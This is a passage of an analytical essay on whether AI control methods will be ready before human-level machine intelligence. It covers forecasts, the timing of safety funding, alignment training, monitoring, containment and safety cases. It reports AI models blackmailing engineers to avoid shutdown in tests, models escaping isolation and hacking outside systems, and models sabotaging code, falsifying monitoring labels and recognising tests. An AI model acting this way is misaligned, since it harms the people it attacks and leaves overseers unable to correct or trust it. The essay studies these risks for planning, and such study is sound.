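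Many economists doubt that employers will stop needing people any time soon. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now, and the economy to grow by 3.5% a year. The experts attributed only about half of the fall in employment to AI. But this scenario falls short of HLMI, because people would still do some tasks better than AI. The study also describes a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which output could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

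People do not get all of their influence from work. Pensioners, for example, can vote and own property. But courts, police and armies enforce those rights, and at present all three depend on people who can refuse an order. Rights would probably outlast the need for human labour for some time, but they would depend on the loyalty of the people or machines enforcing them.

### Mistakes that people can no longer correct

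When a chatbot misbehaves, its developer withdraws it, looks for the fault and trains a better version. This works because the developer notices the problem, has time to act, and faces no resistance. Wiener's bottle factory shows how owners may not notice a problem in time to act when a machine works faster than they can understand it. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would also resist any change to its goals. Planners who accept these arguments pay special attention to the last systems that people can still correct, because mistakes found later would be harder to fix.

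HLMI would match specialists in hacking, persuasion and planning, and its owner could run thousands of copies. It would not have to be superintelligent, though, and a machine slightly better than people at every task could not necessarily outwit all of them together. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI systems to be hard to supervise. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. However, acting to gain power was the only one of the 11 traits Grace and colleagues asked about that the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

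Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control. They think people can respond to a system's worrying behaviour by giving it less power, whatever its abilities. Gradual progress would help, since each generation of AI lets people practise for the next.

That practice is useful only if the lessons carry over. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did, so a fault could stay hidden until a system is powerful enough for it to matter. Nobody can test in advance whether the lessons will carry over, because the test would need a system that is able to resist correction. The argument for treating HLMI as a turning point therefore rests mainly on caution. If planners wrongly assume that mistakes will be permanent, they waste some effort, which is a smaller risk than relying on a later fix that may not be possible.

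### Safety research by machines

Once machines can do research, they can do research on how to control AI. A hundred people working for ten years do 1,000 years of work. Ten thousand copies of an AI with the same ability and speed would do as much in about five weeks. People therefore have little reason to spend a decade on a problem that machines will solve in a week, unless they need the answer before they can trust the machines. Until machines can do research, human researchers do most good by making the first machine researchers honest enough to rely on, and by finding ways to check their work.

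The difficulty is the same as with Good's docile machine, in that people would be taking safety advice from a system they don't yet know to be safe. In practice, AI may also speed up the building of stronger systems before it is much help in controlling them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents try to do AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Much safety research is open-ended, since no score can show that a system will behave well in a situation nobody has thought of.

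Planners who hope machines will help with research argue that checking research is usually easier than doing it. People could give the machines small, well-defined tasks and have one system look for faults in another's work. Anthropic already plans something similar for security. According to Zinner, its policy includes using AI to watch for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

Companies would also have to choose to use their machines this way. A company with 10,000 machine researchers that puts 9,900 of them on making AI more capable will probably widen the gap between capability and control. Outsiders could follow that choice if they knew how companies use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how computing power is allocated, what share of AI research is done by AI, and how well people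 oversee AI agents.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

In three surveys, Grace and colleagues described the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. In the version they presented, AI does nearly all research and development, which speeds up all technology, including AI. This feedback speeds up technological progress more than tenfold in less than five years. The median answer in 2023 was "about even chance" (41–60%).

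The surveys also asked how likely global technological progress was to become dramatically faster within 2 and 30 years of HLMI, and how likely AI was to become vastly better than people in the same periods. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom had asked a question much like the second, about machines that would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The table gives the median answers.

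| What follows HLMI | 2012–13 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 75% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years | | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Much faster technological progress within 30 years | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The argument for an explosion is broadly correct | | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

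These answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, while the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Researchers may have a settled view of what follows HLMI, or they may pick the same round numbers because they have little evidence. The first column is not quite comparable with the rest because Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI was easier to meet.

The median respondent expects a takeoff that lasts years or decades. But anyone who plans to develop control methods during the first two years after HLMI would be accepting a 10% chance of facing vastly superior machines before finishing, which is not a small risk for planners.

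Respondents also considered faster technological progress more likely than vastly better AI. The two answers are consistent if machines of roughly human ability can transform research by working in large numbers. In that case, people could face very fast change even without superintelligence.

Economists disagree about this as well. In a review cited by Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave about even odds of "explosive" economic growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Karger's team also found that experts who disagree about the economy in 2050 differ mainly over what very capable AI would do, and much less over when it will arrive.

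### How an arrival date enters a plan

The date matters because the same work can be worth far more at one time than at another. Toby Ord (2014) explained why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord's main reason for waiting is that the distant future is hard to predict. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger or the wrong kind of AI, or a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of what it would be later.

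Other kinds of work are better done early. A field's direction is easier to correct before many people have followed it, and a person who learns a skill sooner can use it for longer. Ord suggested that an hour spent on recruitment could lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered. Experts at the time gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by about 2040. Ord concluded that for the next decade planners should put more into setting the field's direction, building skills and growing the field, and leave most research on specific risks until later.

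That advice could fail badly if HLMI arrived early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will be able to prepare for a late one. Less work will have gone into the problem if HLMI comes early, so each extra year of work should make a bigger difference.

An invented example shows how these considerations conflict. A fund can pay for 100 years of one researcher's time. HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving early, after the field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work, and an 80% chance of arriving late, after 10,000. Each doubling of the total work adds 10 percentage points to the chance that control methods are ready. The fund can pay for research that helps only if HLMI arrives early, research that helps only if it arrives late, or training researchers. Training adds no work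 in time for an early arrival, but it adds 1,000 researcher-years in time for a late one.

| What the fund pays for | Gain if HLMI is early | Gain if HLMI is late | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research for an early arrival | 1.4 points | 0 | 0.28 points |
| Research for a late arrival | 0 | 0.14 points | 0.11 points |
| Training new researchers | 0 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |

Research for an early arrival of HLMI is worth more than twice as much as research for a late one, even though a late arrival is four times as likely. Training is worth even more. But if the chance of an early arrival rises from 20% to 50%, training and research for an early arrival are worth the same, at about 0.7 points each. Above 50%, the research is worth more. When forecasts move earlier, a fund in this position should move money from training to research that people can use soon.

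Cotton-Barratt built two models along these lines and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the inputs. He defined early AI as arriving within 20 years and late AI as arriving in the 50 years after that. The median estimates were that an early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as a late one, that people could target work on it 1.5 times as well, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. In the first model, these multiply to 3.3, so direct work on an early arrival was worth about three times as much as direct work on a late one. The second model counted only the further work that present work would attract, and in it work on a late arrival was worth about one and a half times as much as work on an early one.

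The numbers were very uncertain. Guesses about how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and varying that guess alone moves the first result from about 0.5 to 10. The estimated likelihoods have also changed since. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, and the safety leaders polled in February 2026 gave even odds of automating over 90% of roles by 2033. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, the first model would favour early work by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1.

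Planners can still focus too much on an early arrival. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median year for AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He urges governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on one. Slow projects can achieve a lot if there is time. For example, when Ord first heard of AI governance about ten years ago, one person was trying to found the field, and it now has hundreds of practitioners.

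According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, planners should also consider how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, since that too may depend on when AI arrives. Uncertainty about the date is not a reason to delay spending. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concluded that funders should probably be spending more now, even though their funds had been growing by an estimated 37% a year.

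### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Kapoor and Narayanan think that planning around a turning point is a mistake that comes from comparing AGI to the atomic bomb. The bomb was a natural goal for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see when it worked and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can establish that it will do the job, and people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

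In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. Electricity and computers spread slowly because businesses had to redesign their work around them, and even during the Industrial Revolution economic growth averaged less than 3% a year. They also argue that the first country to build AGI would not keep its lead for long, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI and such knowledge spreads quickly. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the term allows for very large effects.

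Their essay of November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani puts more emphasis on how far AI may go. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They ask how regulators could make trials faster without losing their purpose. They also want alignment to be only one of many defences, and argue for much more resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand harm from AI.

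This case is convincing for the economy, since AI proved famous theorems in 2026 without any large effect on employment. It is weaker for loss of control, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, and a serious mistake could happen there before any hospital or bank adopts the model. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They think that self-improving AI could have sudden effects and want early warning of it, but they note that a system might count as AGI while being far from improving itself, or the reverse. This is a good reason to choose a different milestone, but not to give up on milestones altogether.

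The concept is vague but still useful for planning. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter the cloud, but they can still sensibly plan to rope themselves together. He admits that the concept becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and thinks people may already be at the edge of the cloud.

### Thresholds that come earlier

Some planners think HLMI comes too late to be a useful turning point, because machines don't reach it until they have mastered the last skill. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, whereas the AI Futures forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If both forecasts were right, AI research would be automated 20 years before HLMI arrived. An AI could also become expert at breaking into computers long before HLMI.

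AI companies have therefore written their safety policies around narrower abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy tracked abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research, and Zinner describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which AI improves.

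For the second route, automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues. Doubling the researchers' productivity is not enough, because more productive researchers may still have to wait for experiments. The company can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, because test results show how good the research was some months ago, and a company that waits for them may decide too late.

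In August 2026, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet reached the threshold.

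On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the one to investors was about the company's direction rather than a single model.

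Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond by recording all critical work on AI development, systematically testing its models' alignment, doing ambitious security research and publishing risk reports for outside review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

A threshold of this kind gives earlier warning than HLMI and is closer to the danger planners have in mind, but it is not much easier to observe. Even specialists with access to the company's private data were unsure whether it had crossed the threshold by July. The threshold also depends on expectations, so its reliability depends on the forecasts behind it. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it had some of its forecasts removed from METR's report, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

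## What would it mean to have control methods in time?

Control methods would be in time if they worked, and people knew they worked, before anyone built a system that could resist correction. That deadline may fall before HLMI, because a system would need only some human abilities, such as hacking, to escape its developers' control. As of the end of 2026, developers have several methods that make AI behave better or detect when it misbehaves, but the leading companies do not trust any one of them alone.

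### Aligned or not, controllable or not

Some control methods align a system, and others let people correct or stop it whatever its goals are. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that people could succeed at either one and fail at the other, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for an imaginary AI that runs a country's electricity grid.

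| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| People can correct or stop it | It balances supply and demand as the engineers intended, and hands over whenever they ask. | It meets its target for few reported faults by not reporting them. The engineers find out, take over and change the target. |
| People cannot correct or stop it | It runs the grid well, but nobody understands the grid well enough to take over or change how it works. | It leaves faults unreported, and the engineers cannot take over without blacking out the country. |

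The top left cell is the best outcome and the bottom right the worst. Druzin and colleagues think an aligned system that nobody can control is arguably better than a misaligned one that people can correct, because the aligned system would still do what people want.

That ranking is useful only to people who know which column they are in. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its system is aligned. The remaining 10% is the risk of an expensive repair if the developer can still correct the system, and the risk of the worst outcome in the table if it can't. A developer who is unsure should therefore keep the ability to correct a system, even if this makes the system less useful. People may also change their minds about what they want from the grid, and only a system in the top row lets them act on that change.

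Training a system to have the right goals overlaps with making sure people can correct it. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would resist being switched off because of its goal, so the right training could also make a system easier to correct.

### Four conditions

Inventing a method before a certain date is not enough. Imagine a checker, an AI that reads everything a company's coding agents do and stops them when they try something dangerous. It protects people only if four conditions hold, and each of them can fail while the other three hold:

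1. The method works on the systems that actually exist. The checker may have caught every dangerous act by last year's agents, in careful tests, at low cost and at every company. This year's agents write programs it cannot follow, and it lets them all through.
2. There is evidence that it works. A reliable checker that nobody has tested looks the same as one that never raises the alarm. Its owners have no good reason to trust it with a more dangerous agent, and would not notice if an update ruined it.
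3. It is cheap enough to use. If checking takes five times as much computing power as the work itself, every company may install a reliable, well-tested checker and then run it on a tenth of what its agents do.
4. Every leading developer uses it. If four companies out of five run the checker on everything, the fifth can still lose control of a system, and the harm need not stop at its own customers.

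If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, there would be only a 41% chance that all four held. The conditions are linked, since a cheap method is more likely to be widely adopted, so the true figure would probably be higher. But a planner who is fairly confident about each condition should still be much less confident that all four will hold.

Companies' safety policies contain a version of the first condition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before the company has safeguards for them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a model's abilities reach the "High" level, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before release. If they reach the "Critical" level, it must do so during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

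The second deadline proved hard to meet in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its coming Astra models might have critical hacking ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published 11 days later, reports that the company was still moving its training and testing to better isolated computers, and that much of that work was paused until it met the new standard. OpenAI noticed the possible ability before its safeguards were ready, and it was able to wait.

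Such promises are also weaker than they sound. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework is voluntary. Under it, the company will halt further development at the critical level until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards, but a company can specify a safeguard without showing that it works. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety policy of this kind in 2025, and found that most measures to manage AI risks were still voluntary.

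OpenAI has since addressed the fourth condition. It argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants all developers to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each agreed threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not set the threshold or explain how to pass the check.

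### Training that shapes goals and character

If training gives a system good goals, the other methods have fewer failures to catch. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on whether it can. In 2025, Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes did seriously wrong things in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried to correct this fault. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% across three kinds of scenario, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

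The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and did the right thing. The rate fell surprisingly little, to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values and explained its choice. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much text.

Next they used examples in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. The model improved as much as before with one twenty-eighth of the text, and did better on a broader automated test of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

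In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related tests, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

These results suggest that a model can learn something general, because lessons about giving advice carried over to its own behaviour. They also show that training can make test scores misleading, since a low score can mean either that the model has improved or only that the test is no longer informative. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude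 Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

Training of this kind easily meets the condition on cost, but it is unknown whether it will work on much more capable systems. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every released Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. They also found that trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that the models had not fully adopted the character. They consider the alignment of superintelligent AI to be still an unsolved problem.

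### Oversight and interpretability

Oversight means judging a system's work and correcting it, both in training and in use. People can no longer do all of it themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company handles its most capable models from training to release. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), mentions a project in which 10,000 agents worked together on a famous mathematical problem. If each agent took one step a minute and a person needed ten seconds to read a step, the company would need more than 1,600 people reading at any one time to read every step.

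Developers therefore use AI to check AI. At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer looks at what coding agents are about to do and returns risky steps to the employee in charge, so people read only the doubtful cases. This costs less than having people read everything, and it scales with the number of agents. But the checker may share the faults of the system it checks. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI. These studies don't show how often such behaviour happens, only that it can. But if a model gives false labels even sometimes, its developers need another way of checking it, and at some point that has to be a person or a very simple program.

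Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. If it succeeded completely, developers could read a system's goals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour. The methods they have in 2026 are much more limited. OpenAI runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to slower, more expensive checks. These detectors can show that the activity resembles activity seen in earlier trouble, but not what the model is trying to do.

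Developers also cannot yet fully explain why their successful methods work. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, do not know exactly why documents about the constitution teach a model more than conversations with the same content, so they cannot predict well how their methods will work in new settings. They say the field needs better interpretability, among other things, before it can be confident that a model is aligned.

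Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is much easier to read than their internal activity. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't, so OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. Monitoring written reasoning depends on models continuing to write down what matters. A later model could reason less openly, and the method would then fail the first of the four conditions when it was most needed.

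### Monitoring, containment and halting

Monitoring means watching a system for dangerous actions. Containment limits what it can reach, for example by training it on computers without internet access. Neither requires the system to have good goals, so developers depend on them most during training, when nobody knows what the model's goals are. 日本時事新聞 reports OpenAI's view that developers cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

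An incident in July 2026 supports the view that some control methods are needed before HLMI arrives. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to get a full picture of their abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which nobody had told them to attack. The main model involved, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, was far from HLMI.

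Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes security incidents involving models from two other companies, Anthropic and Meta. In Meta's case, an outside testing company had misconfigured its computers, and the model reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. A barrier's strength therefore depends on how well people set it up as well as on its design.

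OpenAI concluded that isolation alone cannot contain very capable models, and now combines several layers of safeguards. If three layers each have a one in ten chance of failing independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But if the same skill gets a model past all three, the chance is still about one in ten. A model that is good at hacking may have such a skill, so adding different kinds of layers helps more than adding layers of the same kind. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack its barriers, to find weaknesses before a model in training does.

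Before the July incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models could use tools. In August it made this monitoring compulsory for its more capable models, and by November it was monitoring all use of its most advanced models in research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. A rich company can afford that, but competitors that monitor less gain a noticeable advantage.

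An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent in training found a limited way onto the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. That was slow by the company's standard for the most serious alarms, under which staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

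OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into a program. If the system breaks down, the models stop as well. This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In September, most of the delay came from people deciding what to do, and a faster system doesn't shorten that part.

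A halt also works only on computers that the company runs, so it cannot stop a copy that has escaped or a model that other people have downloaded. Druzin and colleagues add that if a system is part of a power grid or the financial system, people may be able to switch it off but unable to bear the consequences. American lawmakers have planned an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but a law could more easily make companies build such a switch than make a country able to manage without the system.

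### How would anyone know that the methods are ready?

Passing tests is the simplest evidence that a system is under control, but it proves less than people tend to assume. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests, we can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about three cases in 1,000. An agent that does a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to about 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption is getting weaker as models recognise tests more often and, Bengio and colleagues add, exploit loopholes in them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for blackmail and similar acts, but Kutasov and colleagues say they do not treat this as a guarantee.

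Other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must explain what could go wrong and why it won't, instead of listing the tests it has run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

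A simple safety case for a training run might make three claims: the model cannot reach the internet, staff will soon know if it does, and they can stop it before it does serious harm. The incident of 20 September shows why it is useful to separate these claims instead of making a general statement that the run was "safe". The first claim was false and the second was true. The third depended on the model doing nothing worse than asking a chatbot questions for two and a half hours.

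Safety cases for AI are still far from this ideal. OpenAI calls them something to work towards, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. A developer that trains a much more capable model has evidence mainly about weaker ones, while an airline can learn from millions of flights in nearly identical aircraft.

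It also matters who judges the argument. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outsiders see some of the evidence, since independent testers examine the most capable models before release, and METR and Redwood Research published reports on the July incident. But the company can continue training without convincing anyone outside it, and the people who decide would bear the commercial cost of a delay.

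Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

### Can the evidence arrive before the danger?

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that people's survival depends on what AI systems will be able to do, what they will be motivated to do, and how people respond. Several of the most basic debates about these matters remain open, and he does not expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. He puts the odds of a catastrophe that kills everyone at roughly even, and concludes that people must act while still uncertain and should pause AI development now. He also warns against letting disputes that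 nobody can resolve take up the time needed for urgent decisions.

If Irving is right, the second of the four conditions may be impossible to meet for a superintelligent system, because good evidence would come only from building one.

The opposite view is that control is ordinary engineering. Nobody proved that aircraft were safe before the first flight. Engineers built them, investigated crashes and improved the designs, and they still have no final solution to flight safety. Kapoor and Narayanan take a similar view, that people can practise on each generation of AI.

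Experience at the AI companies gives this view some support. After a new model caused incidents inside OpenAI, the company turned the failures into tests. Versions that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI began monitoring where a whole series of actions was leading, as well as whether each action was allowed. Anthropic took a similar approach to blackmail by its models. It found the fault, tested explanations for it, looked for a remedy that also helped in unfamiliar situations, and applied it to its next models.

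Mowshowitz welcomes such safeguards but thinks they don't solve the real problem. If a model will get around its restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task, its developers have limited the damage without aligning it. They are still in the top right cell of the earlier table and are relying on staying in the top row. That may be acceptable for a coding agent, but it becomes less acceptable as systems get better at avoiding correction.

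Engineers can learn only from failures that they notice and survive. Their record so far is good. OpenAI found and stopped both the July and September incidents, and Anthropic's training has improved one generation of Claude after another. But Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for a fault like a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. These successes therefore all came while mistakes could still be corrected, whereas Irving worries about the first mistake that can't be.

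## How could HLMI arrive before the control methods?

HLMI could arrive before the control methods because several forces speed up work on capability more than work on control. AI already helps to build better AI, gains in capability are easier to measure, some kinds of safety work go little faster with more people, and a company that waits for safeguards may fall behind its rivals. Companies may also let AI agents run their research before anyone knows whether the agents can be trusted to do so. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this estimate covers only capability.

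### Two uncertain dates

The HLMI date is when HLMI arrives, and the control date is when adequate control methods are ready, meaning they work, people know they work, and every leading developer can afford them and uses them. Nobody knows either date, so each is estimated as a range of possible years, with a probability for each year. The probability of the scenario is the chance that the control date comes after the HLMI date.

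In a hypothetical example, the HLMI date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a median of 2033 and a standard deviation of five years, so it has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2028 and 2038. The control date has a median of 2038 and the same standard deviation. The two dates are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. The HLMI median matches the answer of the safety leaders polled in February 2026, but the control median is not based on a survey.

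The gap between the dates then also follows a normal distribution, with a median of five years and a standard deviation of the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7.1 years. Control is late whenever the gap is above zero. Zero is 0.71 standard deviations below the median, so the probability that control is late is 76%. The table shows how this probability changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance that control is late |
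|---|---|
| Medians of 2033 for HLMI and 2038 for control, independent dates | 76% |
| The same medians, with a correlation of 0.8 between the dates | 94% |
| HLMI delayed by five years, to a median of 2038 | 50% |
| Standard deviations of ten years instead of five | 64% |
| A 20% chance that control methods are never ready | 81% |
| Medians swapped, with control expected in 2033 and HLMI in 2038 | 24% |

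A correlation of 0.8 means that when HLMI comes later than expected, control usually does too, as could happen if a shortage of chips slowed all AI research. The standard deviation of the gap shrinks to 3.2 years, so a gap of five years rarely closes by chance. The correlation would reduce the risk only if control were ahead, in which case it would cut the 24% in the last row to 6%.

Delaying HLMI by five years brings the chance of late control to 50% whatever the correlation, but only if the delay does not also delay the control methods. A pause in training new models, for instance, would leave safety researchers without new models to study. A 50% chance is also a poor target. If the two dates are independent, HLMI would have to come about 14 years later than in the first row for the chance to fall to 10%.

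The example is simplified. Control methods may not arrive on a single date, because a method that is adequate for one generation of AI can fail on the next. The danger may also begin before HLMI. If a system could escape correction three years earlier, in 2030, the chance that control methods arrive too late would rise from 76% to 87%. The two dates can also affect each other, since nearly human-level AI might help finish the control methods. Late control methods would not necessarily lead to disaster, because people might be lucky or might decide not to use what they had built.

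### AI that speeds up AI research

In the example, seven years of capability work and twelve years of control work remain from 2026 at the present pace. If AI doubled the speed of both, HLMI would arrive in three and a half years and the control methods in six, so control would be two and a half years late instead of five. If AI doubled only the speed of capability work, the gap would grow to eight and a half years. For control to be ready first, AI would have to speed up control work more than 1.7 times as much as capability work.

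The best evidence about capability is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

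The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

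It is harder to say how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR's guess of 80% applies to the current pace, and METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. A new training method might be. Epoch AI linked an earlier jump in the pace of progress to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration. AI progress can therefore speed up sharply without AI doing the research.

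Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning on this point because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models made that view untenable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the more careful forecasters of time horizons, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

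A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI helps researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more computing power. If each normally contributes half of the growth and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
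2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work must speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times.
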